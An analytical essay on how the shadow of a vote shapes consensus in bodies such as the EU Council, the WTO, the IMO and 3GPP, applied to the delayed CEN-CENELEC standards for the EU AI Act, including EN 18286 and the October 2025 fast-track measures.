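No AI feature seems to have led to a challenge at 3GPP in 2025 or 2026. Challenges are rare on any subject. The agenda of one September 2025 plenary had an item for challenges and technical votes, but 3GPP recorded no documents under it.

Companies have disagreed about AI but have handled those disagreements in other ways. One question was how to collect data from phones to train the AI models that run on them. According to 3GPP, a plenary decided not to write binding specifications on this in Release 20, to avoid doing the same work for 5G and 6G in parallel. The Fukuoka plenary also had to prevent several groups from studying the same uses of AI with incompatible assumptions. According to Ofinno, the plenary gave each use a lead group and planned to review the arrangement in September 2026. RAN4, for instance, leads on using AI to manage radio resources.

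At another plenary, in June 2026, the longest argument about new work was over an AI system that compresses speech for calls over very slow satellite links. According to *The new work*, a guide to that meeting's decisions, the difficulty was the training data, including what the law requires and how far 3GPP itself should be involved. The plenary approved a revised version of the project and referred the data question to 3GPP's Project Co-ordination Group. If that group can't reach consensus, its chair can call a vote among the seven partner organisations, and five votes in favour would be enough.

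## Evidence from treaty bodies and the EU Council

Governments have sought consensus first and kept a vote in reserve for much longer than 3GPP's companies have. Researchers who study them often describe this as bargaining in the "shadow of the vote". They claim that members work out who would win under the official voting rule, even when nobody expects to use it, and settle on something close to that result.

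The International Monetary Fund (IMF), which lends to countries in financial trouble, gives more votes to countries that contribute more money. The chair of its executive board normally sums up the "sense of the meeting" instead of holding a vote. *What Consensus?* (Gould, 2016) explains that the IMF defines this as a position supported by directors who have enough votes to carry the question, so the chair is in effect counting votes without holding a formal vote.

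Few organisations state this so explicitly, and governments rarely admit that they gave way because they expected to lose. So researchers have looked for indirect signs, such as which organisations adopt consensus rules, how long decisions take and how often members openly disagree.

### Who wants a consensus rule

Lockwood Payton (2010) argues in *Consensus Procedures in International Organizations* that states want consensus when they expect to lose votes. By this argument, poor countries would want it at the IMF, where rich countries have most of the votes, and rich countries would want it in the UN General Assembly, where each country has one vote. The General Assembly adopts about three-quarters of its resolutions without a vote, although the UN Charter does not mention consensus.

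At the UN conference on the law of the sea, which began in 1973, developing countries made up well over two-thirds of the participants and could have won any vote. But the countries able to mine the deep seabed refused to negotiate under majority rule, and a treaty without them would have been worth much less. So the developing countries accepted a rule that the conference would not vote on substance until two-thirds of it had agreed that consensus could not be reached. The conference voted in 1982 and adopted the treaty by 130 to four, with 17 abstentions. The United States voted against the treaty and did not join it.

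To see whether this pattern is general, Lockwood Payton collected the voting rules of more than 250 international organisations founded since 1944. Of these, 102 had a formal voting rule other than unanimity, and 18 of the 102 also had a written consensus procedure. In all of the 18 except the EU, members had to try for consensus first and vote if they failed. At least one major power had helped to found 78% of the organisations with a consensus procedure, compared with 59% of those with only a voting rule.

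This fits the idea that consensus rules come out of bargaining between strong and weak states, but the evidence is thin. With so few cases, a gap of this size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.12). More suggestively, the percentages imply that, of the 18 organisations, major powers helped to found all nine that used weighted votes but only five of the nine that gave each state one vote. Perhaps weaker states asked for consensus in return for accepting unequal votes. The data can't confirm this, because they record the rules and the founders but not who asked for what. They also don't show whether the voting rule affected any later decision.

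Gould built a separate dataset of 219 organisations and found that consensus has spread quickly. It is the main decision rule in 27% of those founded between 1945 and 1989 and 60% of those founded between 1990 and 2012. Organisations use the term for very different practices. The International Renewable Energy Agency, for instance, can declare consensus on matters of substance even if two members object.

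Gould's explanation is that consensus keeps governments' positions secret. A recorded vote shows voters what their government supported, while consensus lets a minister accept a deal in private and complain about it in public. Elected leaders have more to fear from voters than dictators do, so organisations with more democratic founders should use consensus more often. They do, but in the fullest version of the analysis the effect is significant only at the 10% level. American membership made no significant difference, which doesn't support the theory that powerful states are behind the trend.

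If Gould is right, some governments avoid votes because of the publicity, whether or not they would win. In the bargaining model, that makes voting less attractive and the threat of a vote less credible. Ofinno gave a similar reason for the 6G compromise at 3GPP.

### Did majority voting speed up the EU?

The Council of the EU, where ministers from member governments adopt laws, offers better data because its members have used the same procedures thousands of times. Its voting rules have also changed. Under the Luxembourg compromise of 1966, a government could insist on unanimity when it felt important national interests were at stake, even if the treaties allowed a majority vote. According to the usual history, this paralysed the European Community until treaty reforms in 1987 and 1992 extended majority voting.

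Golub's *In the Shadow of the Vote?* (1999) tested this account on decisions from 1974 to 1995. One of its methods was event history analysis, which estimates how likely a pending proposal is to pass at a given moment and what changes that likelihood. Golub found that decision-making in the 1970s was far from paralysed, that historians had greatly overstated the effect of the Luxembourg compromise, and that the reforms slowed legislation.

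This weakens the case that a credible vote is enough to make committees work faster. But the reforms also gave the European Parliament a larger part in making laws, which added steps, so majority voting may have saved time that the new steps then used up. Voting could also change the text without shortening the talks, because a government that fears losing a vote might accept a text it likes less after just as many months.

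Golub also found that the effect of the voting rules depended on what the governments wanted, as the bargaining model predicts. If all the governments want roughly the same law, the voting rule hardly matters. Majority voting also helps little if a determined group is large enough to block the law under either rule. It makes the most difference when the holdouts are too few to form a blocking minority.

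### Consensus built from blocking minorities

Between 1994 and 2006, Council members adopted an average of 82% of legislative acts without any votes against or abstentions, although the rules usually allowed a majority to outvote the rest. Häge (2012), in *Coalition Building and Consensus in the Council of the European Union*, argues that consensus can arise simply because governments want to be part of a blocking minority, which the others can't ignore, even if they don't want consensus itself.

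Häge turned this into a computer simulation. Each government's position on two issues is represented by a random starting point on a 21-by-21 grid. The governments take turns, and one that already belongs to a blocking minority stays where it is. Otherwise, it joins the nearest other group if that group is at least as large as its own. The simulation ends when one group is large enough to win a vote, which counts as a contested decision, or when every government belongs to a blocking minority, which counts as consensus.

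With 25 members and a 72% threshold, 18 votes win and eight can block. In one typical run, the members had formed groups of 12, nine, three and one after two rounds. The group of three then joined the nine, and the single member joined the 12. That left groups of 13 and 12, each too small to win but large enough to block, so they had to agree with each other.

Häge ran the simulation 1,000 times for each size of the EU and compared the results with the real figures.

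| Members | Years | Acts adopted without opposition or abstention | Simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1994 | 75% | 89% |
| 15 | 1995–2003 | 82% | 85% |
| 25 | 2004–2006 | 86% | 85% |

The last two rows are impressive, especially because consensus became no rarer after the EU took in ten new members in 2004. Most other explanations imply that it should have become rarer, because newcomers who arrive in large numbers are less likely to absorb a culture of compromise, and trading favours is harder among 25 governments than among 15.

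But the simulation depends on a generous assumption. In the typical run, the groups of 12 and nine could have struck a deal and outvoted the other four governments. Häge assumes that they wait because each group hopes to grow and get better terms. That is plausible, but if large groups often made early deals, there would be more contested decisions. The figures also cover only laws that passed. Between 5% and 10% of the Commission's proposals never pass, and the Commission probably doesn't propose some laws because it expects too much opposition.

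A law on batteries shows how the process can work. In late 2004 the governments disagreed about whether to exempt cordless power tools from a ban on cadmium, and about what share of used batteries countries should have to collect. At first they held many different positions, but within a month nearly all of them had joined one of three groups, with 117, 104 and 91 votes. Blocking the law took 90 votes, so each group could do it alone. The ministers exempted power tools but promised a review after four years, and set the collection target at 45%, between the 40% and 60% that different groups had wanted.

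Belgium, Ireland, Italy and Greece still abstained, so by Häge's definition the decision was not a consensus. The deal gave each large group something, and the four governments it left dissatisfied had 60 votes between them, too few to block it.

In this account, the voting rule produces consensus because minorities try to become large enough to block a decision. A higher threshold lets a smaller minority block, which makes consensus more common. Häge predicted that a cut in the Council's main threshold from 74% to 65%, due in 2014, would reduce the share of consensual decisions from 88% to 63%. CEN now has the thresholds that the Council adopted in 2014, while CENELEC's are closer to the Council's old ones. If Häge is right, countries should oppose or abstain on approved standards more often in CEN than in CENELEC. Comparing vote counts from the two organisations would be a simple test.

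### The WTO's missing vote

Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) can vote but almost never do. The WTO's founding agreement requires them to decide most questions by simple majority, with one vote each, if they can't reach consensus. Some decisions need a larger majority, such as three-quarters of the members for a binding interpretation of the trade rules.

In *Decision Making in the World Trade Organization*, Ehlermann and Ehring (2005) found hardly any votes in the WTO or its predecessor, the GATT, after 1959, apart from routine ones on new members and exemptions. One exception was in 1985, when the United States obtained a vote on whether to hold a special session about starting a new round of trade talks. In 1995 the WTO held postal ballots on Ecuador's membership and a few exemptions, even though members had already agreed on the content. Few ballots came back, and many were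 late. Since then members have decided these questions by consensus too.

Because nobody expects a vote, one country can hold out for a long time. In 2003 a single member blocked a decision on poor countries' access to medicines until late August, eight months after the deadline. Some of those involved described the decision as a matter of life and death for thousands of people in Africa, yet no member asked for a vote.

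Ehlermann and Ehring want to restore what they call a "visible shadow of a vote". They think that if a vote were a real possibility, members would block consensus only to protect important interests. They don't propose frequent votes or decisions by narrow majorities. They also suggest that committees refer their deadlocks to the WTO's General Council, as the rules already require, because a country might find it harder to defend a minor objection there. Disputes at 3GPP also ended in compromise more often when they were due to go to a plenary.

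Their case has grown stronger since 2005, when they could still cite the appointment of judges to the WTO's appeals body as a difficult subject on which consensus worked. The United States has since blocked those appointments, and the body stopped hearing cases in December 2019 because it had too few judges. Well over 100 members have backed a proposal to fill the vacancies but have not forced a vote.

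Steinberg (2003), in *In the Shadow of Law or Power?*, argues that consensus at the WTO hides the greater influence of members with large markets. Trade rounds have started with bargaining that roughly respects countries' legal equality, but the United States and the European Community have used their power to close them. When the Uruguay Round ended in 1994, for example, both left the old GATT and joined the new WTO, so a country that rejected the new agreements would have lost the access to their markets that the old one guaranteed. Steinberg calls the consensus rule "organized hypocrisy" and says powerful states keep it partly because it helps them find out what weaker states will accept.

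Although their conclusions differ, Ehlermann and Ehring agree with Steinberg that only large members can keep up a veto for long, and that consensus partly takes the place of weighted voting. They disagree about how much difference a voting rule could make. Steinberg argues that a small exporter gives way because it needs to sell to America, and would still need to after winning a vote. Ehlermann and Ehring think many disputes are less serious, and that countries block decisions in them mainly because they lose so little by doing so.

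Steinberg is probably right about the largest bargains, though even there it matters that the powerful couldn't rely on the formal rule. Lockwood Payton describes how a group of developing countries and middle powers held up the Uruguay Round before it began. The United States, the European Community and Japan changed the agenda to satisfy them, and would probably have lost if they had pushed for a vote. Ehlermann and Ehring's proposal seems more promising for procedural questions and minor rules, where no country would leave or retaliate over the result. Nobody can say how well it would work, because the WTO has never had a period of credible votes to compare with the present.

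### How a vote stopped the shipping deal

The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN agency for shipping, also usually works by consensus. But in 2025 its members voted twice on the same climate plan, with opposite results.

The plan, called the Net-Zero Framework, would set limits on emissions from ships' fuel and charge ships that exceed them. In April 2025 members approved the text by 63 votes to 16, with 24 abstentions. To make it binding, they still had to adopt it in October with two-thirds of the votes.

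Most people expected them to do so, according to Atchison (2025), in *IMO*, a report for the ammonia fuel industry. But the United States threatened trade sanctions and other retaliation against countries that supported the plan, and support weakened over the summer, according to Beveridge & Diamond's *Net Zero Framework for International Shipping Postponed for One Year* (2025). At the October meeting, delegates also argued about how the rules should take effect. Under the proposed procedure, the rules would take effect automatically unless enough countries objected. Some delegates wanted to require explicit acceptance from each country, and the classification society Bureau Veritas reports that this deepened the split.

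On the last day, members voted 57 to 49 to adjourn for a year, as DNV's *Decision on the IMO Net-Zero Framework delayed for one year* (2025) records. They never voted on the plan itself. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net Zero Framework* (2025) called the week possibly one of the most contentious in the IMO's history.

| Date | What members were asked | For the framework | Against or for delay | Share for the framework |
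|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | Vote to approve the text | 63 | 16 | 80% |
| October 2025 | Vote to adjourn for a year | 49 | 57 | 46% |
| Spring 2026 | No vote; researchers counted stated positions | 59 | 51 | 54% |

If the same 106 countries had voted on adoption, the opponents could have stopped the plan with 36 votes instead of 57. Adjournment needed a simple majority, which is harder for opponents to reach, but it let a government under pressure from both sides vote for more time without rejecting a climate agreement that it had recently supported. A vote on procedure can therefore defeat a text that members might have been embarrassed to vote down.

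The case also shows that the threat of a vote can first help a proposal's supporters and later help its opponents. After April, the supporters had good reason to expect to win in October and little reason to offer concessions. Actions by the United States outside the negotiations then made that win less likely, so holding the vote that was meant to complete the deal now put it at risk.

IMO (2025) announced that members would use the year to work towards consensus. They met again in London in spring 2026. Ship & Bunker's *MEPC 84* reports that researchers at University College London counted 59 countries that supported the framework as the basis for further work and 51 that wanted to reopen it. Neither side had a two-thirds majority. Schuler's *IMO Climate Talks Stay Alive as Carbon Plan Survives U.S. Pushback* (2026) reports that delegates kept negotiating instead of forcing a vote.

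By then the opponents were in the minority, and several of them had come to favour consensus. Saudi Arabia, Russia, the United Arab Emirates and five other countries insisted that any framework should rest on it, according to National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). Saudi Arabia had proposed the adjournment vote six months earlier, according to *IMO* (2025), a ports industry news item. Lockwood Payton's theory predicts this kind of change, although the oil producers might have argued for consensus anyway.

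Support seemed to grow over the summer. In September, observers thought at least two-thirds of countries favoured a central system for charging ships and rewarding early adopters, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). But five more days of talks in November did not settle the details. On 30 November the IMO dropped its plan to resume the adjourned session that week, so members can't adopt the framework before 2027, according to PortNews' *IMO postpones vote on global shipping emissions rules until at least 2027* (2026).

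Even with a two-thirds majority, the supporters might have had reason to wait, because the IMO's rules allow countries with half of the world's shipping tonnage to block an amendment after its adoption. Panama and Liberia, which have two of the largest registered fleets, were among the opponents, according to cash.ch's *Kein verschärftes Klimaschutz-Regelwerk für die Schifffahrt* (2026), a Swiss news report. Opponents could therefore have blocked the amendment a few months after a narrow vote to adopt it.

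### Automated cars and AI at the UN

WP.29, the UN forum that writes technical rules for vehicles, uses both voting and consensus. Its subjects include automated driving, where AI increasingly does the driver's work.

Under an agreement from 1958, a new regulation needs four-fifths of the votes cast. The EU casts up to 27 votes as a bloc on behalf of its member states. The agreement has around 60 parties, so the EU can block any regulation but can't pass one alone. If the parties cast 50 votes, for example, a regulation needs 40, and the EU needs 13 from other parties. Japan and Britain each need allies to block a regulation. A country that loses the vote does not have to apply the regulation, which makes losing easier to accept.

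The United States and China have not joined the 1958 agreement. They belong to a separate 1998 agreement, under which the parties adopt global regulations by consensus and a single vote against blocks a regulation. In 2026 the forum had drafts on automated driving systems under both agreements. This is close to a natural experiment, because many of the same officials worked on the same subject under two decision rules. If the wording differs on points where an American or Chinese objection could have blocked only the 1998 agreement's draft, the difference would be direct evidence of the veto's effect. Each country's existing laws would complicate the comparison, since the United States lets manufacturers certify their own cars and Europe requires approval in advance.

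The ITU, whose 2012 conference in Dubai ended in a split, held its main policy conference in Doha in November 2026. The 179 participating states set their AI priorities by consensus, according to IT-Online's *Governments strengthen global cooperation on digital technologies* (2026). They agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, support the development of international AI standards and help developing countries build the skills to benefit from AI.

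The same conference chose the organisation's secretary-general by vote. *ITU Member States re-elect Doreen Bogdan-Martin as Secretary-General* (Business News This Week, 2026) reports that Bogdan-Martin won a second term with 164 of the 173 votes. Only one candidate can hold the job, so delegates can't compromise on it as they can by rewording a text until everyone can live with it.

The consensus on AI is weak evidence about voting, because few governments would object to secure AI or better skills, and the priorities leave the difficult choices to others, including the standards committees. A proposal to put the ITU in charge of a subject that SC 42 already covers would be a harder test. The United States and Europe might oppose it, and developing countries could have the votes to pass it.

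### How far this applies to standards committees

National bodies in ISO can't avoid a vote the way WTO members do, because the enquiry ballot is scheduled in advance. The threat of a vote, which Ehlermann and Ehring want to make visible in the WTO, is therefore already present in ISO. Gould's explanation for avoiding votes should matter less for AI standards, since outsiders rarely see the vote counts and newspapers are unlikely to report that a national body voted no.

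Whether members must accept decisions they opposed also matters. EU governments and JTC 21's members must, while SC 42's members usually don't have to, so the Council is a better guide to JTC 21 than to SC 42. The law of the sea conference is closer to the IETF, because the losing side in either can walk away.

Outside pressure is probably weaker in standards committees. DIN and BSI can't impose tariffs, and a large company that threatened its customers over a ballot could be breaking competition law. Companies can still trade favours, as Simcoe suggested they do at the IETF. Governments may also take more interest as AI standards become more valuable, and the IMO's members had a comfortable majority for their framework until one powerful government fought it.

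The findings are hardest to apply to working groups, because experts sometimes change their minds because of an argument. Diplomats usually have instructions from home, and the governments in Häge's simulation are never persuaded by arguments. If three experts object to a test for AI systems because they think it gives unreliable results, a good experiment might satisfy them, regardless of how many votes their countries had.

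National bodies deciding how to vote on a finished draft are more like the governments Häge studied, since they can look for others with similar objections and work out whether they have enough votes to block it. Häge could follow the battery negotiations week by week because the Council's working documents are on a public register. Researchers have no similar record of how national bodies look for allies before a CEN or CENELEC ballot.

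## The EU AI Act standards: consensus under a deadline

The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI Act standards in May 2023, while lawmakers were still negotiating the act. The EU published the final text in July 2024. By then CEN and CENELEC had accepted a deadline of April 2025, according to the JTC 21 secretariat's presentation to the Council of the EU. The experts therefore had about nine months to turn the finished law into standards.

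CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. They acknowledged that the work would run into 2026, according to Kroet's (2025) Euronews report, *EU standards bodies flag delays to work on AI Act*. Kroet gives the original target as August 2025, four months later than the secretariat's date. The Commission issued a new request in the second quarter of 2025, with a deadline of August 2026. The rules for high-risk AI were due to apply that same month, so companies would have had almost no time to adapt even if JTC 21 had met the new deadline.

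### Too few experts or too many objections

According to CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, Commission officials told its November 2025 plenary that the delays were largely due to a shortage of technical expertise. That seems right for some drafts. The group writing the standard on datasets, for example, had no working draft yet and was asking for more contributions.

The risk management group had plenty of contributions, and it received the more than 400 requests to reconsider answers to comments. People make these requests when they still disagree after seeing the group's answer, so many were probably about substance. To save time, the group had already set aside some material on specific risks, which it planned to turn into a separate catalogue in 2026.

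The secretariat's explanation was that the standards were complex and the first of their kind, and that consensus takes time. It also asked national bodies to make sure their comments were high-quality and reflected a national consensus, which suggests that some had not done so.

Gornet, who interviewed JTC 21 experts, also found that the AI Act's aim of protecting fundamental rights as well as safety confused technical specialists, who were under pressure to deliver good standards on time. Gornet argues that standards bodies avoid hard choices about values by keeping their standards general, and that the main standard on trustworthy AI could largely repeat the law.

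Suppose two experts disagree about a tool that ranks job applicants. One would allow its error rate for women to be up to two percentage points higher than for men, and the other would allow five. Both could accept a clause requiring "appropriate accuracy for all groups". In many committees that would settle the matter, but the disagreement could return when someone had to apply the standard.

It is harder to avoid disagreements through vague wording in a harmonised standard because the Commission checks the text. Its checklist requires wording clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and tests that others can reproduce. According to the European Commission, when officials reviewed all the drafts in February 2025, the main problems were how detailed the technical requirements were, how the standards fitted together and what each should cover. If the drafts were too general, as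 Gornet's interviews suggest, the experts had to reopen disagreements that vague wording had let them avoid.

### The boards' measures of October 2025

CEN-CENELEC JTC 21 reported that on 30 September 2025 the technical boards of CEN and CENELEC stopped it from registering new projects unrelated to the Commission's request. The freeze lasts until the requested standards have been through their enquiry ballots and the working groups have dealt with the comments. A company that wants a standard on something else therefore has a reason not to hold up the requested ones.

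At a meeting on 14–16 October the boards went further. They wanted the standards to be available by the end of 2026, and CEN-CENELEC announced two exceptional measures:

- If a draft passes its enquiry ballot, CEN and CENELEC can publish it without a final ballot. JTC 21 then deals with the comments in the next version, which it starts preparing immediately after publication.
- A small group of experts who are already active in JTC 21 finishes six of the most delayed drafts. The working groups receive these drafts "for information and final comments" before the enquiry.

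CEN committees could already skip the final ballot. According to CEN, the committee normally resolves the comments from the enquiry first, then decides whether to publish the text, hold a final ballot or run a second enquiry. The October measure let CEN and CENELEC publish first and leave the comments for later.

CEN's policy on when a national body may vote no at the final ballot helps show who loses leverage.

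| Vote at the enquiry | When the member may vote no at the final ballot |
|---|---|
| Yes | The technical content has changed substantially, or the Commission's assessor has given a negative assessment |
| No | The committee rejected the member's technical comments, or the text has changed so much that the member can't accept it |
| Abstention | The technical content has changed substantially |

If a member breaks this policy by voting "no" and that vote defeats a draft, the committee's secretary asks the member to reconsider. If the member refuses, the technical board decides what to do.

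A country that voted yes at the enquiry therefore can't normally use the final ballot to protest that the committee ignored its comments, but a country that voted no can. Without a final ballot, the country that voted no loses its second chance to oppose the draft, although it might have been outvoted anyway, since the draft had already passed once.

The delay in handling comments probably matters more. Normally, even countries that voted yes can argue for their comments while the working group revises the text, and organisations for consumers, workers and small businesses can do the same, although they have no vote. Under the October measure, they would all have to wait for the next version while companies built their compliance systems around the first.

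The measure, which is meant to save time, could also cause a draft to fail because it makes voting yes riskier. CEN's policy tells members to vote yes only if they could accept the draft without their comments. Suppose that 29 countries vote: 12 like the draft as it is, five oppose it, and 12 would accept it with some corrections. If those last 12 expect the group to make the corrections, they may vote yes despite the policy, and the draft gets 24 votes. If they expect CEN to publish the draft uncorrected, some will vote no. The draft needs 16 votes to reach CEN's threshold of 55% of the countries, so it fails if nine of the 12 vote no.

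The drafting group leaves individual experts with less leverage. An expert who receives a finished draft for "final comments" can do much less to delay a clause than in a working group, and may have no vote. National bodies still vote at the enquiry.

According to its policy, CEN measures consensus in the working group, at the enquiry ballot and at the final ballot. For a delayed draft that passed its enquiry, the October measures could leave the enquiry ballot as the only one of these measurements.

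### The argument over the measures

The leaders of several of the standards projects wrote to CEN and CENELEC asking them to restore the consensus process. According to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025), they objected to "handpicked experts" finishing the drafts and argued that this broke the organisations' internal rules and the core principles of standardisation. *Speed vs Safety* (2025), by the law firm CMS, reports that the fast-tracked drafts dealt with trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and that some drafters thought the faster process was likely to do serious harm.

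On the day the letter became public, CEN and CENELEC defended the measures as exceptional and temporary, according to MLex's *AI standards diversion consensus is ‘exceptional,’ EU standard-setters say* (2025). They said that they had consulted the organisations representing consumers, workers, small businesses and the environment, that the working groups would still see each draft, and that anyone could still comment during the enquiry. The Commission supported them.

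The boards have a strong case for letting committees skip the final ballot, because their rules already allowed it. Their case for letting committees publish a standard before discussing the enquiry comments is weaker. Consensus requires an attempt to take everyone's views into account, and a committee that publishes first has done this only for views expressed before the enquiry.

Small drafting groups often write better text than large ones, and the IETF's AI Preferences group tried one too. The experts lost little if the working groups could send a draft back. But if "final comments" meant that they could only suggest corrections, the project leaders were right that the boards had replaced consensus with something else.

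JTC 21's chair worked with the convenors and project leaders on an implementation plan meant to take the experts' concerns into account. The plan does not seem to be public, so it is hard to tell how much of the original decision it kept.

### EN 18286 from unanimity to approval

The working group on quality management unanimously agreed on the draft of EN 18286 on 14 October 2025, the day the boards' meeting began. That is more than consensus requires, yet the draft failed the enquiry ballot that closed on 22 January 2026.

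The experts and the national bodies were different people, and the national bodies may have disliked the text. The circumstances also gave them reasons to vote no. They knew about the shortcut, so they could not count on anyone dealing with their comments before publication. The draft also referred readers to the risk management standard for more on fundamental rights, as the sample published by iTeh Standards shows, and that standard was still a working draft. In November the Commission had proposed delaying the high-risk rules, which made it less urgent to accept an imperfect standard. No national body seems to have published its reasons, so there is no way to tell which of these mattered.

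The shortcut applied only to drafts that passed the first ballot, so EN 18286 still needed a final ballot, which it passed in June. The working group had 140 days between the two ballots to deal with the 1,288 comments, most of which it would otherwise have left for the next version.

One change to the text is publicly visible. The enquiry draft was for "organizations that provide AI systems". The approved version adds that it is primarily for organizations that place high-risk systems on the market or put them into service, and that it is not specific to any sector. The focus on high-risk systems brings the scope closer to Article 17, which applies only to those systems.

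This may have been a concession to countries that voted no. By November 2025, JTC 21 had already approved very similar wording for another standard, although without the term "high-risk", so the editors may have been making the standards consistent with each other. Both explanations could be true, and the comments that would settle the question are not public.

CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) credits the consumer organisation ANEC with contributing from the beginning. According to Digital Policy Alert's dates, EN 18286 began to apply as a harmonised standard exactly a year after the working group reached unanimous agreement.

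### The other drafts

The remaining standards are well behind JTC 21's schedule from the end of 2025. The table compares that schedule with their status in July 2026, as reported by Danish Standards, which runs JTC 21's secretariat, and in *AI ACT and Standardization* (2026), a data sheet from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité.

| Draft | Plan in late 2025 | Position in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management | Finish the draft by mid-December | In public consultation until 30 July |
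| Cybersecurity | New draft before Christmas, comments settled by the end of January | In public consultation until 30 July |
| Logging, transparency and human oversight | Start the enquiry on 23 January | Split into three; logging in consultation until 20 August |
| Conformity assessment | Start the enquiry by February | Still under development |
| Datasets | Working draft around the end of the year | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |
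| Bias | Working draft around the end of the year | With the Commission; consultation expected in September |
| Computer vision | Consult on a working draft until 17 December | Public consultation finished; comments being processed before a new vote |

The consultation dates are from Denmark, and the European deadlines may be slightly later.

Splitting the standard on logging, transparency and human oversight may have helped. Experts probably find it easier to agree on what an AI system should record than on what a person supervising it should be able to do, and work on logging no longer has to wait for agreement on the other two subjects. But if the drafts go to separate ballots, experts can't trade a concession on one subject for one on another.

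No results from the summer's enquiries seem to be public yet. If the risk management standard passed, JTC 21 could use the shortcut. If it failed and then took as long as EN 18286 did, its final ballot would close in mid-December 2026 at the earliest. The standards on bias and on datasets are further behind, and JTC 21 is unlikely to have them ready by the end of the year.

As of July, no AI Act standard was known to have used the shortcut. EN 18286 failed its enquiry. JTC 21 planned to process the comments on the computer vision draft and hold another vote, either because that draft had also failed or because the committee chose the slower route.

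### Pressure from the Commission

The Commission has no vote in JTC 21, but its officials confirmed in November 2025 that they would assess every requested standard before the enquiry. According to CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act*, publication of the remaining standards depends on a positive assessment.

An early assessment can save time, since a standards body might otherwise approve a standard that the Commission won't cite. It also gives officials influence over the text before any country votes, as the rewrite of the cybersecurity draft showed.

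A negative assessment can also change votes, because CEN's policy then allows a country that voted yes at the enquiry to vote no at the final ballot. The Commission has no vote, but it could therefore turn a comfortable majority into a defeat.

Hennessy and Mügge examined this influence in *European standardization in flux* (2026), using documents and ten interviews with policymakers, standards experts and others. They conclude that the Commission has been unusually active in working group discussions, especially on fundamental rights. The Commission told the Ombudsman that its representatives help experts understand the law but do not draft the standards. Both accounts can be true, because experts are likely to change a clause themselves if an official explains that it will probably fail the assessment.

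The interviews were off the record, and the researchers chose people partly by who was willing to talk, so others can't easily check the findings. The interviews also ended in March 2025, before the boards intervened. But the Commission's written reply to the Ombudsman broadly supports the findings, since it describes officials attending working group meetings and identifying problems early.

Hennessy and Mügge use the term "shadow of hierarchy" for the possibility that a government will step in if private rule-makers fail. This resembles the shadow of the vote in treaty bodies, except that someone outside the committee would decide.

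The Commission's strongest way to intervene would be to write common specifications. Following them also gives a presumption of conformity, so companies would no longer need JTC 21's standard. In the earlier bargaining model, the majority's text is worth 100 to the majority and leaves a holdout 40 worse off, and no vote is possible. Suppose the Commission's text would be worth 50 to the majority and leave the holdout 30 worse off.

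| Chance that the Commission steps in if talks fail | Least the holdout will accept | Most the majority will concede | Midpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| 20% | 34 | 90 | 62 |
| 80% | 16 | 60 | 38 |

At 80%, the threat has about the same effect as a vote with even odds, which gave a midpoint of 40. At 20%, it changes little.

In February 2026 the Commission told the Ombudsman that it was not planning common specifications. It would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate, and in the meantime it might issue guidance to fill the gaps. An expert holding up a draft therefore had little reason to fear that the Commission would take over soon.

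Common specifications could also encourage someone to hold out. A consumer group might expect the Commission to write stricter rules than a committee full of companies would. If the Commission's text would be worth 10 to the group instead of -30, an 80% chance of getting that text would raise the least it would accept from 40 to 48.

### Moving the deadline

On 19 November 2025, during JTC 21's plenary meeting, the Commission proposed that companies should not have to follow the high-risk rules until standards and other support were available. This would help companies that wanted to comply but didn't yet know how. It would also give companies that disliked the rules an incentive to hold up a standard, since doing so could help to postpone the rules.

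Lawmakers chose fixed dates in December 2027 and August 2028, so another objection in a working group does not delay the law. But they have already moved the dates once, partly because the standards were late, and some participants may expect them to move them again.

The later dates also weaken the case for the October measures. When the boards adopted them, the rules were due to apply in August 2026, and an imperfect standard could reasonably have seemed better than none. If JTC 21 finishes the risk management standard in early 2027, companies will still have most of a year to prepare.

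### A substitute for the threat of a vote?

Every JTC 21 draft has to go through an enquiry ballot. In December 2025 the committee was also launching two internal ballots on its trustworthiness drafts. It did not publish the questions, but they were probably about whether the drafts were ready for enquiry. The logging draft still went out months later than planned.

The outside pressure worked differently from a threatened vote, which makes a minority consider what it would lose if the majority got its way. A negative assessment from the Commission can defeat the majority too, so even a unanimous working group has to take it seriously. Such an assessment is most useful for settling disagreements about what the law requires. When two clauses would both satisfy the law, the experts still have to choose between them.

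The cybersecurity rewrite is the clearest evidence that this pressure changed a text, and no national body had voted on that draft. The evidence that it made JTC 21 faster is much weaker. The Copenhagen calendar set strict time limits for resolving comments, which should have had some of the effect of a scheduled vote, but most of the drafts in the table were still delayed by several months. The delays might have been longer without the boards' measures. EN 18286, the only requested standard known to be finished, left its working group before those measures could have affected it, and the working group reopened the text because national bodies voted it down.
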